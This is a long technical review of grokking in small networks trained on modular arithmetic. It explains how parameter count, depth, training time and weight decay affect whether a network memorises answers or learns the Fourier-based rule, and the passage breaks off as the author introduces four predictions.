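# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks: how parameter count, depth and training time matter, and what grokking studies show

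## Memorising, generalising and grokking: the background

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers gradually until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. A network can do this by memorising, which means storing the answer to each example, or by generalising, which means computing something that also works for new examples. Either way, the network gives the right answers on the training examples, but if it has only memorised them, it has no basis for answering new ones.

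Much of what researchers know about how networks come to memorise or generalise comes from very small networks doing arithmetic. With these networks, an experimenter can list every possible question, check every answer and, with a lot of effort, work out from the network's internals how it reaches its answers.

### Training a network on modular addition

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. With some number p in place of twelve, usually a prime, a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For p = 113, a and b each run from 0 to 112, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs with one right answer each. The pair (100, 30) adds up to 130, so its answer is 130 − 113 = 17.

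An experimenter picks a fraction of the pairs at random as the training data, for example 30 per cent, or about 3,830 pairs. The other 8,900 or so are the test data, also called validation data. The network never trains on them, so its accuracy on them measures generalisation. Random guessing is right less than 1 per cent of the time. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5 or that the symbols stand for quantities.

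For each pair, the network outputs 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. The loss, which measures how wrong those probabilities are, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over the pairs. A network that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of about 4.7, and one that gives every right answer a probability near 1 has a loss close to zero. The loss never reaches zero because no probability reaches exactly 1, so training continues to change the network after accuracy on the training data reaches 100 per cent.

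A network's parameter count is the number of adjustable numbers it has, which are called weights or parameters. Training usually adjusts them by gradient descent. At each step, the computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training time is measured in steps or in epochs, which are full passes through the training data. Depth is the number of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so depth limits how many computations a network can carry out one after another.

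Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each training step. A weight then keeps its size only if the gradient keeps pushing against this shrinkage, and training favours the solution with smaller weights when two solutions fit the data equally well.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind current language models, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In a transformer layer, attention moves information between positions in the input, and then a block of simple units called neurons processes the result, so even one layer allows two computations in sequence. The network has about 227,000 weights, nearly sixty for every training pair. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the pairs for p = 113, using all the training pairs at every step, so one epoch is one step. Weight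 decay removed a thousandth of each weight per step, enough to halve a weight in about 700 steps if the gradient did nothing to maintain it.

Such a network could learn a table with 3,830 entries, which would be perfect on the training data but useless on (100, 30) if that pair were missing. It could also learn the rule, which fits in one line and covers all 12,769 pairs. Solutions between these two are possible as well. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) point out in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that a network can store the answers twice as efficiently if it treats a + b and b + a as the same question. A table with that shortcut would also get roughly three in ten of the unseen pairs right, because their mirror images are in the training data.

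A circuit is a part of a network's computation that produces some of its correct outputs and can be studied on its own. A memorising circuit gives the right answer only for particular training examples. A generalising circuit implements a rule that works on both training and unseen examples. A network may contain both kinds at once.

### The first grokking experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2021), in *Grokking*, first reported at a conference workshop that a network can move from memorising to generalising extremely late in training. The group, then at OpenAI, released the paper more widely the following January, and that version (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022, *Grokking*) remains the usual reference. Their tasks were tables of operations on two symbols. Most used arithmetic modulo 97 (addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials), and some used the 120 ways of rearranging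 five objects, where "multiplying" two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols.

The best-known run by Power and colleagues used division modulo 97, with half of the equations as training data. Training accuracy came close to 100 per cent in fewer than 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. An experimenter who stopped at step 50,000, already a long run by ordinary standards, would have concluded that the network had only memorised its training data. Power and colleagues ran this example without weight decay to show how late the improvement can begin; most of their other experiments used weight decay and a budget of 100,000 steps.

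The generalisation delay is the time between fitting the training data and reaching high accuracy on unseen data, and it grows steeply as the training set shrinks. On the rearrangement task, when the network trained on between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point removed raised the median time to 99 per cent validation accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. Going from 30 to 25 per cent therefore multiplied that time by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, fell with less data, because there was less to store. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy tended to rise together and the delay mostly disappeared.

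Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes to training that Power and colleagues tried. On some tasks, the network did not generalise within the step budget. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed even with 95 per cent of the table in its training data, which it had memorised. A network of the same size, trained in the same way, can thus learn a rule on one task and only store answers on another.

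### The rule that the network learned

In the *Grokking* experiments, the main evidence that the network had learned a rule was that it got unseen pairs right. Nanda and colleagues worked out what their network for p = 113 computes. It turns the numbers into angles, adds the angles and reads off the answer, rather than carrying digits or subtracting 113 when the total gets too large. It does this in the following steps.

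1. Each number becomes a point on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network holds this angle as the two coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). With k = 1 the circle is a clock face with 113 hours. With k = 14 each step from one number to the next covers fourteen of those hours.

2. The network combines the two angles. It has only their coordinates, so it needs the identities taught in school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The attention part and the neurons between them do this multiplying and adding. The remainder takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the same point: 130 hours on a 113-hour clock is the same direction as 17 hours.

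3. For each candidate answer c the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This quantity is largest, exactly 1, when c equals a + b modulo 113.

4. It adds up the results for several frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

The last step is needed because a single frequency peaks at the right answer but gives some wrong candidates almost the same score. For k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, hardly distinguishable from the right answer's 1. For k = 35, the same wrong candidate scores −0.990. The network of Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, a candidate off by 8 about 1.4 and a candidate off by 16 about 2.6. This algorithm is called Fourier multiplication, after the mathematical technique of splitting a signal into waves of different frequencies.

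Several tests support the view that the network uses these waves to compute its answers, and so has learned a rule for this task. The five cosine terms account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits over all pairs and candidates. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the logits, the network did worse than guessing. When they deleted everything except those frequencies, the test loss fell by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest of the logits was noise. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, each using its own three or four frequencies, and networks with two layers also learned it. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) found a closely related method in a much simpler network for p = 67, with 24 neurons and no attention.

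### The rule forms before test accuracy shows it

Nanda and colleagues' network fitted its training data early but reached high test accuracy only after roughly 10,000 epochs. Because they knew the algorithm the network finally learned, they could look for it in copies saved earlier in training. They used two main progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly while test performance jumps.

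Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the key frequencies and a constant. It shows how well the rule would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. This deletion should barely affect stored answers, because they are spread over all frequencies. If excluded loss is high while ordinary training loss is low, the network must be relying on the rule even for pairs whose answers it once stored.

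| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat, still high | rises | begins to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

Although training loss and test loss both stay flat for 8,000 epochs in the middle phase, the network is steadily replacing its memorising circuits with a Fourier circuit that gives the same training answers. The Fourier circuit is in place well before test accuracy jumps, but accuracy stays poor until weight decay removes the leftover memorising circuits, which add noise to the output for every unseen pair. On this account, the Fourier circuit replaces memorisation because it gives equally good answers with smaller weights. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) instead attributes the delay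 to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights.

A version of excluded loss that tries all 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest effect gave broadly similar curves, which suggests that the gradual progress is not an artefact of Nanda and colleagues picking the five frequencies the trained network ended up using. A more serious limitation is that the measures require a finished, fully understood solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of networks, describes progress measures as tools that researchers derive from the end of training and then apply to earlier stages, with grokking as the most complete demonstration so far. Nanda and colleagues say that they cannot predict when the jump will come. In their five runs with identical settings, memorisation was over by about epoch 1,400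 every time, but the later phases came at different times.

### Two meanings of one word

Writers use "grokking" in two senses, and some disagreements about it disappear once it is clear which is meant. The wider sense covers any sudden improvement on unseen data, while the narrow sense covers only generalisation that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. Partway through *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a published conversation, Dmitry and Kaarel discover that Dmitry has been using the wider sense and Kaarel the narrow one. Dmitry prefers the wider sense because, he argues, a generalising circuit forms in much the same way whether or not memorisation has finished. Most of the modular addition networks that he and Nina Rimsky trained grok only in the wider sense, because their sudden improvement came long before training accuracy had passed 50 per cent.

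An experiment by Nanda and colleagues shows that generalisation can be sudden without being delayed. They trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, using new random pairs at every step. With ten billion possible pairs, almost none repeated, so memorising answers would not have helped. Training loss and test loss fell together, in abrupt drops, as the network learned one digit of the answer after another. When they trained the same network on only 700 fixed examples, training loss fell first and test loss dropped abruptly later.

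*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) uses the narrow sense and reports the effect in models other than neural networks, including linear regression. This sense suits questions about training time better because only it involves a generalisation delay to measure. The other sense can be called "sudden generalisation". The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. A network can generalise late without weight decay, as the division run in *Grokking* did. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition when they removed weight decay and put nothing similar in its place, but this does not show that late generalisation always requires weight decay.

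Grokking in the narrow sense is also sensitive to the experimental settings. For p = 113, Nanda and colleagues saw it when they trained on 30 to 50 per cent of the pairs. With 10 or 20 per cent the network was still memorising after 40,000 epochs, and with 60 per cent or more it generalised at once. With p = 53 and the original weight decay it never generalised, and they had to make the decay five times as strong. With p = 401 they could not produce a delay at all, because the network memorised and never generalised on 5 or 10 per cent of the pairs, and generalised immediately on 20 per cent. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on a simpler task and found a similar pattern for weight decay. Generalisation was delayed in a band of settings between those that left the network memorising and those that led it straight to the rule. Looking back on his write-up with Lieberum,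 Nanda called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state" and warned against treating it as the key to how language models learn. For the present question it is useful more narrowly, as a case where both kinds of circuit demonstrably exist in one network and an experimenter can change one quantity at a time to see which kind prevails.

### The claim about size, depth and time

A common intuition drawn from these experiments is that networks in general need enough parameters and training time to learn a rule rather than memorise answers. Dmitry, in the conversation with Kaarel, estimates that a circuit for one memorised example has an effective size of about one weight, so gradient descent can find it quickly. A rule such as Fourier multiplication has many parts, which are of little use until they work together. In a comment on Nanda and Lieberum's write-up, Thomas Dullien argues that a network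 with few parameters must use all of them to memorise its data, leaving no capacity for a more general solution to develop.

The traditional advice in machine learning, by contrast, favours simpler models. Pearce and colleagues explain that these are less prone to overfitting (doing well on training data and badly on new data) because they have to treat many cases alike, and they list smaller models among the remedies. In their own work on modular addition with p = 67, they placed the numbers on a circle by hand, and a network with five neurons then learned to add them perfectly. The whole construction has 20 parameters, too few to store a table of answers.

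Both lines of thought sound reasonable, but they cannot both be right about parameter count. The runs on modular addition settle only a little of this. If Nanda and colleagues had stopped training their network at epoch 5,000, it would have behaved as a memoriser, even though it had partly learned the general rule. This gives some support to the claim about training time, at least within the range of settings where grokking occurs. On depth, the runs show that the rule can appear in a network with a single layer.

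The claim is that networks with few parameters, few layers or short training tend to learn simple memorising circuits, and that increasing only one of parameter count, depth or training time, on the same task and data, makes a generalising circuit more likely to replace them.

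## In what sense memorising is simpler

The claim that small or briefly trained networks learn simple memorising circuits is ambiguous, because "simple" could describe a single stored answer or a whole table of them. Storing the answer 17 for the pair (100, 30) is about the least a network can learn, but storing an answer for each of the 3,830 training pairs means learning 3,830 times as much.

Measured in bits, the rule is more complex than one stored answer and far simpler than a table of answers. An answer between 0 and 112 carries about 6.8 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of 113. A table for the training pairs therefore needs about 26,000 bits, and a table for all 12,769 pairs about 87,000. In a common programming language the rule is "(a + b) % 113", which takes thirteen characters, or 104 bits, not counting what is needed to run the program.

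DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, make the same comparison using the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe both the model and whatever it leaves unexplained. A lookup table leaves no data unexplained, but it takes up as many bits as it saves, so it compresses nothing.

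*The generalization phase diagram*, by Dmitry Vaintrob, gives the example of a program that conjugates French verbs. The program needs a routine for each regular class and a separate entry for each irregular verb. An entry is shorter than a routine, but a routine covers far more verbs, so a programmer who is short of memory keeps the routines and drops the entries for irregular verbs.

### The bucket of circuits

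Vaintrob built this comparison into a model in a series of posts in 2025. He calls it a cartoon, and he pictures a network as a bucket of circuits that work side by side, each making its own contribution to the logits. Two numbers describe a circuit. Its complexity is, roughly, how many weights training must set correctly before the circuit works. Its benefit is how much it reduces the error, averaged over all inputs. *The memorization-generalization spectrum and learning* measures benefit on a logarithmic scale, because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds of the right answer and logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum. The complexities and the benefits of all the circuits in a network then add up. Efficiency is benefit divided by complexity. (Other authors measure a circuit's cost by the size of its weights, which gives a different notion of efficiency.)

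Suppose that a network trains on all 12,769 pairs for p = 113. A stored answer has a complexity of about 1 unit and helps with 1 input in 12,769. A rule circuit, meaning the machinery for one frequency of the Fourier algorithm, helps with every input. It has a complexity of about 113 units, because each of the 113 numbers needs its own position on the circle. These illustrative values ignore constant factors and logarithms, and assume that a circuit helps equally wherever it helps at all. Efficiency, the share of inputs helped per unit of complexity, is then 1/12,769 for the stored answer and 1/113 for the rule circuit. The rule circuit is therefore 113 times as efficient as one stored answer and 113 times as complex, while the complete table is 113 times as complex as the rule circuit.

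The rule's advantage over memorising shrinks with a smaller training set. With 3,830 training pairs, each stored answer covers a larger share of the set, so the rule circuit is only about 34 times as efficient as memorising.

Vaintrob holds that learning moves from small circuits to larger ones, and that efficiency has less effect on the order than it would for a programmer. A programmer with a fixed budget of complexity would choose the most efficient circuits first. For the 3,830 training pairs, the two orders fill the same budget with very different circuits.

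| Complexity budget | Cheapest circuits first | Most efficient circuits first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 100 stored answers | 100 stored answers |
| 1,000 units | 1,000 stored answers | 8 rule circuits, 96 stored answers |
| 4,000 units | 3,830 stored answers, 1 rule circuit | 35 rule circuits, 45 stored answers |

A real network would stop after a few rule circuits, since more of them add little once the right answer clearly scores highest. The entry for 4,000 units with the smallest circuits first is a bigger problem, because the network learns the rule only after it has stored every training answer, when almost no training error remains to reduce. Vaintrob acknowledges in a footnote to *The memorization-generalization spectrum and learning* that if this simplified picture were literally true, networks with capacity to spare would memorise all their data and never grok. He adds that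 the rule circuits in modular addition tend to appear at similar times, often after most of the stored answers, so networks do not simply learn circuits one by one either.

### Removing circuits with noise

Tempering removes circuits from a trained network by running a sampling algorithm that combines ordinary gradient steps with random changes to the weights. The temperature controls how much the loss may rise in exchange for letting the weights vary more freely. According to *Memorization-generalization in practice*, the noise should destroy the least efficient circuits first and stop when the increase in loss becomes large compared with the temperature. Stored answers, which the network learns first, should also disappear first, because each constrains one weight for a very small reduction in loss. A rule circuit constrains more weights, but it should last longer because the loss would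 rise steeply without it.

The cartoon also gives a testable prediction about the learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, which is a branch of statistics. In the cartoon, this coefficient corresponds to complexity divided by benefit, the inverse of efficiency. It is p² for a stored answer, or 12,769 when p = 113, and p for a rule circuit. The learning coefficient should therefore grow in proportion to p in a network that generalises and to p² in one that memorises.

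Vaintrob and Nina Rimsky had already found this pattern in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project. They trained one-layer networks on addition for primes up to 53, with five runs for each prime. The learning coefficient, which they estimated by sampling, was close to 8p, twice the theoretical minimum for a single circuit. They also trained networks of the same design on 80 per cent of the entries in a random table, which has no rule to find, so these networks could only memorise. Up to p = 25, their estimated coefficient matched the number of stored entries, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, 0.8p² is 500 and 8p is 200. The fit was worse for larger tables, probably because the networks were too small to store them.

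If 8p still held at p = 113, the rule would be about 14 times as efficient as a stored answer, well short of 113 times but still a clear advantage. Two other observations support the cartoon. For p = 53, the networks contained between four and seven rule circuits, yet their estimates differed by only about 10 per cent, as they should if the coefficient reflects the circuits' efficiency and not their total size. The largest design had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest but only slightly higher estimates, so the complexity of what a network has learned can stay nearly constant while its parameter count triples.

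The measurements are less convincing as a record of training. Vaintrob and Rimsky saw their estimate change along with test loss as the network learned, but a commenter on the project could not find the point in the curve where generalisation began, and suggested that falling training loss explained the change equally well. Another reader, responding to *Memorization-generalization in practice*, objected that changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which should not change the learning coefficient. That is correct under the coefficient's strict mathematical definition, which is a limit, but Vaintrob uses the term for a value measured at one level of noise, and that value can differ between levels.

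### The low-hanging fruit prior

A popular explanation of why networks generalise is that training favours the simplest overall solution. A simple solution leaves many weights free to take almost any value, so it fills a large region of the space of possible weight settings, and training is more likely to end in a large region than a small one. Solomonoff complexity is one way to make this idea exact. Under this measure, a task is more complex the less likely a randomly chosen program is to perform it. By that standard, the rule should be much simpler than the full table, so it is hard to see why a network would memorise first.

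Vaintrob and Rimsky proposed an alternative in 2023, the low-hanging fruit prior, where a prior is a built-in preference for some solutions over others. They argue that gradient descent responds only to what lowers the loss now, so it makes the easiest improvement first and then builds on it. In their example, one solution consists of two circuits that each need 10 weights set correctly and that each reduce the loss independently. Another solution with the same loss needs only 15 correct weights, but does nothing useful until all 15 are in place. The second solution is simpler overall because it needs 15 correct weights instead of 20, but it is harder to find. If each weight were a coin flip, a blind search would need about 1,000 tries for each of the two small circuits and about 33,000 for the large one.

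A network can learn a table of stored answers first, even though it is the more complex solution, because the table consists of thousands of pieces and each one lowers the training loss as soon as the network learns it.

Vaintrob and Rimsky tested the idea with images that combined a handwritten digit and an abstract pattern, both carrying the same label. A network could classify an image by the digit or by a memorised pattern, and they set up the two tasks so that each needed roughly 100 weights. The network learned both at comparable rates, as one would expect if training adds any piece that is useful. Either method alone would have been enough, so a strict preference for the simplest overall solution would have left one out. Their modular addition networks fitted the idea less well, because rule circuits often formed in pairs or threes, which would rarely happen if training added one piece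 at a time.

In *The memorization-generalization spectrum and learning*, Vaintrob still recommends Solomonoff complexity, a measure of overall simplicity, as a rough first account of which solutions networks tend to learn, except for solutions that training cannot easily reach. The two positions are compatible if overall simplicity determines which solution a network ends up with after long exposure to noise, and ease of finding determines the route it takes to get there.

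### Measuring complexity while a network groks

If the full table is the complex solution, a network that groks should first become more complex and then simpler. DeMoss and colleagues looked for this pattern by compressing networks at different stages of training. They wanted to measure Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No general method can compute it, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit.

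Compressing the raw weights does not work, because they are mostly noise left over from the random starting values and from training, and noise does not compress. When DeMoss and colleagues tried it, the file size hardly changed during training. Their method first simplifies the network by replacing each grid of weights with an approximation that keeps only the strongest patterns, then rounding the numbers that remain. If this changes the training loss by less than a set tolerance, they compress the result with bzip2, a standard compression program. They try many combinations of approximation and rounding and keep the smallest file. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with simpler approaches.

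They trained transformers with one layer on addition and multiplication modulo 113, using 20 per cent of the pairs, and transformers with two layers on subtraction and division, using 30 per cent. In the networks they regularised, meaning that they restrained the weights during training, complexity rose while the network memorised and fell as it generalised, on all four tasks. Without such restraint it rose and stayed high, and the networks did not generalise. (The division run by Power and colleagues shows that a network can generalise without weight decay, so this outcome depends on the set-up.)

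The tolerance allowed the loss to change by 1, on a scale where pure guessing scores 4.7, so the compressed copy could be a good deal worse than the original. The same rise and fall appeared with other tolerances, however. The regularisation is a more important concern. Besides using weight decay, DeMoss and colleagues added noise to the weights and penalised weight grids with many equally strong patterns. That penalty pushes the network directly towards low complexity as they measure it, so it must account for part of the fall. When they measured complexity by rounding alone, networks trained with only weight decay did not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction.

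They also connected complexity to a guarantee about unseen data. With high probability,

test error ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the network's complexity, n the number of training examples and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the formula is informative only if K is below about 2n. With 2,554 training pairs, the entire network would have to fit into about 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes. None of the networks compressed that far, so the guarantee does not cover them, even though they got the unseen pairs right.

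Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, measure a network's complexity by the function it computes, whatever its weights look like. Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and the number of pieces indicates how complicated the function is. The linear mapping number extends this count to networks whose functions curve smoothly. To calculate it, one runs the network at 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between two examples. If the outputs also follow a straight line, the two examples share a linear mapping and score 1; the more the outputs curve, the lower the score. The scores for all pairs of examples form a matrix. The linear mapping number is 2 to the power S, where S is the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues after their absolute values are scaled to sum to 1. If the examples fall into c equal groups, with perfect scores inside each group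 and zero between groups, the result is exactly c.

Liu and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on 80 per cent of the examples in three tasks: addition modulo 31, the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and XOR on five-digit binary numbers, which gives a 1 wherever two digits differ. In every task, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorising and generalising, and it varied roughly linearly with test loss. The overall size of the weights had no such simple relation to test loss. On addition, one network had memorised its data by step 200 and generalised by step 7,600, and far more of its examples shared linear mappings at the later point. Sharing was also high before training, when the network was close to a linear function. By this measure, too, the network begins simple, becomes complex when it memorises and grows simpler again as it generalises.

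On XOR, the linear mapping number rose again briefly after the network had generalised, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that, for each digit, the network can either handle the four combinations of two bits separately or treat (0,1) and (1,0) as the same case and handle three. With five digits this gives 20 or 15 mappings, which matches the turning points, but the researchers did not look inside the network to check. The measure showed progress between memorising and generalising only in the first hidden layer. Its values for the other layers levelled off soon after the network had memorised its data.

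Miller and colleagues regard explanations based on the linear mapping number and on weight size as two instances of one account, in which a network first fits its data with a complex solution and then gradually moves towards a simpler one. DeMoss and colleagues are more sceptical of weight size as a measure of complexity, because a network with small weights can still store a lot of detail in fine differences between them. Both groups agree that in these arithmetic tasks the network that has memorised its training data is the complex one.

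### From small budgets to memorising circuits

This makes it possible to state the argument behind the common claim more exactly. It has three premises.

1. A network consists of separable circuits, each with its own complexity.
2. Training finds the less complex circuits first.
3. A small budget of parameters, layers or training steps runs out before training reaches the more complex circuits.

Stored answers are the least complex circuits, so a small budget should leave a network with those and little else.

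Memorisation and the general rule can be separated reasonably well in modular addition, where Nanda and colleagues could delete the rule's frequencies and watch the effect. Even there, the two may overlap. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the network memorises through a perturbed version of the mechanism that later produces the rule, and weight decay then removes the noise and refines the features. If so, the memorising circuit is partly an unfinished rule, and it makes little sense to measure the simplicity of each separately. *The generalization phase diagram* warns that even simple programs rarely divide neatly into circuits, since some parts work on the results of others, and that real tasks can have many levels of exception between a rule and a stored answer.

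Kaarel and Dmitry give a plausible explanation for why networks memorise answers before they learn the rule. The random starting weights probably contain something close to any given stored answer, so the gradient towards it is strong from the first step, while a rule circuit that has barely started to form adds little to the gradient. Kaarel adds that in a network with more weights than examples, the gradients for different examples point in nearly unrelated directions. A single step can then improve almost all of them at once, so storing thousands of answers together takes far less time than storing them one by one.

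This order is a tendency that depends on the training settings. It disappeared when Nanda and colleagues trained on 60 per cent of the pairs. It also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), networks trained on 20 per cent of the pairs for p = 127 found the Fourier solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but a memorising solution at 0.005. Dmitry and Rimsky had mostly seen larger learning rates help networks learn the rule, up to an optimum that varied with the network and the prime. These changes in settings don't alter the rule's complexity, and two functions of equal complexity can take very different times to learn, so complexity alone doesn't determine learning time.

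The premise about budgets is the weakest, because it treats three different limits as one. A limit on parameters restricts the total that a network can store, and the table needs more storage than the rule. In the units of the cartoon, the 3,830 training answers take up 3,830 units and five rule circuits take up 565, so a network with a capacity of 1,000 units can hold the rule but not the table. A single rule circuit fails to fit only below about 113 units, and a network that small could store at most 3 per cent of its training answers, which hardly counts as memorising the data. Thomas Dullien's argument that a small network uses all its weights for memorising therefore needs an extra assumption, which the cartoon cannot test, that stored answers fill the network first and training never replaces them.

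The cartoon leaves out depth. A circuit has the same complexity whether its operations run in parallel or in sequence, but a limit on layers restricts only how many operations can run in sequence. It can therefore rule out a simple circuit with many successive steps while allowing a more complex one with few. For modular addition, one layer is enough for both the rule and the table. The low-hanging fruit prior suggests that training will tend towards parallel circuits even in a deep network, though later circuits can build on the outputs of earlier ones and so gradually form a long chain.

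Training time best supports the claim that memorising is simpler. Stored answers can form in parallel, so the time to memorise depends mainly on how hard each answer is to find, and much less on the large total size of the table. A circuit that computes the rule usually takes longer to form, so a short run can end when the network has stored its training answers but doesn't yet have a working rule.

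## Circuit efficiency: why a rule can replace stored answers

A network that has stored all its training answers already gets every training example right, so it isn't obvious why further training should build a rule as well, or why the stored answers should then fade. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turn Nanda and colleagues' explanation, that the rule gives equally good answers with smaller weights, into a theory with testable predictions. On their account, three ingredients together are enough to produce grokking:

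- The network can form a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and both fit the training data.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits for the same weight norm.
- Training builds the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one.

The cost of a circuit is therefore the size of its weights, not their number as in Vaintrob's cartoon.

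### How weight moves from one circuit to the other

A network turns its logits, the scores for the possible answers, into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose all 112 wrong answers in addition modulo 113 have a logit of 0. If the right answer has a logit of 5, its probability is 0.57; at 10 it is 0.995, and at 15 it is 0.99997. The network answers correctly in all three cases, but its loss falls from 0.56 to 0.005 to 0.00003. Once a network gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. A network usually does this by making its weights larger.

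Weight decay works against that growth. The weight norm, P, is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and training minimises

total loss = classification loss + (α/2) × P²,

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. The classification loss is the one just described. The slope of the other term with respect to any weight is α times that weight, hence the proportional shrinking at each step. Training settles where the gain from larger logits no longer outweighs the cost of larger weights.

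Suppose two circuits fit the same data. The generalising circuit needs a norm of 1 for each unit of logit, the memorising circuit needs a norm of 2, and the right answer has a total logit of 10. If the circuits use separate weights, their squared norms add.

| Logit from the memorising circuit | Logit from the generalising circuit | Squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 400 |
| 9 | 1 | 325 |
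| 5 | 5 | 125 |
| 2 | 8 | 80 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 |

The total logit is always 10, so every row has the same classification loss on the training data and only the weight-decay term differs. Starting from pure memorisation, each small transfer of logit to the generalising circuit lowers the total loss, until the split reaches 2 from memorisation and 8 from generalisation. A little memorisation remains because the penalty grows with the square of the norm, so the first unit of output from any circuit adds little penalty.

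The example also shows how a gradual transfer can produce a sudden jump in test accuracy. On an unseen pair, the generalising circuit still raises the score of the right answer, while the memorising circuit may raise the score of a wrong one. At a split of 9 to 1 in favour of the memorising circuit, the wrong answer scores higher, and the right answer overtakes it only once the generalising circuit becomes the stronger of the two.

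Varma and colleagues prove a more general result for circuits that give identical logits on the training data. They assume that multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, as happens in a simple network with κ layers. If κ is less than 2, each circuit's share of the output at the lowest total loss is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is the circuit's weight norm when it produces a standard output. In the table above, κ = 1, so halving the norm multiplies a circuit's share by four. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit provides all the output.

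They then checked in a simulation that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking. The simulation's two circuits were fixed lookup tables, and training could change only their strengths. Each strength was the product of two numbers, so the gradient on one number was weak while the other was small. The two numbers started at 0 and 1 for the memorising circuit, and at 0 and 0.005 for the generalising circuit. The generalising circuit needed half the norm of the memorising one but started to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. It then replaced the memorising circuit, while the total weight norm fell and test loss dropped late. When the generalising circuit needed twice the norm of the memorising one, it never grew. When it needed less norm and had the same starting values as the memorising circuit, test loss fell together with training loss.

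The order of events was similar in a real network learning modular addition, in a run that Varma and colleagues picked at random. By step 200, the network had fitted its training data and its weight norm had peaked. By step 1,500, the norm had fallen and the generalising circuit was contributing more to the right answer than the memorising one. Test loss began to fall only at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. But both circuits gained strength between steps 200 and 1,500 while the norm fell, so some of the fall came from shrinking weights that neither circuit needed. The measurement of the circuits is also rough, because it counts everything that fits the Fourier algorithm as the rule and everything else as memorisation, which tends to overstate the rule's contribution.

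### The critical dataset size

So far this section has assumed that the rule is more efficient than stored answers. Varma and colleagues derive this by considering what happens when an example is added to the training set. If the network already predicts the new answer correctly, it can keep the same weights, so its efficiency stays the same. If it predicts the wrong answer, its weights have to change, and it generally needs a larger norm to produce the extra answer with the same confidence. The new network cannot on average be more efficient than the old one, because if it were, it would already have been the better solution for the smaller training set.

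A generalising circuit gets new examples right, so its cost doesn't depend on how many there are. A memorising circuit fails on nearly every new example, so its cost rises with the size of the training set, D. With only a handful of examples, storing the answers should be cheaper than building the machinery for the rule. Somewhere in between, the two costs cross:

norm of the memorising circuit at D_crit = norm of the generalising circuit,

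where both circuits produce logits of the same size. D_crit is the critical dataset size. Well above it, training should end with the rule, and well below it with stored answers. Some tasks have so few possible examples that even the full table falls short of D_crit.

The strength of weight decay, α, doesn't appear in this condition because it multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. Stronger weight decay may make the replacement faster, but it shouldn't change which circuit has the smaller penalty.

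### Four predictions and their tests

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on one-layer transformers, mostly on addition modulo 113. As in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the networks saw all the training pairs at every step.

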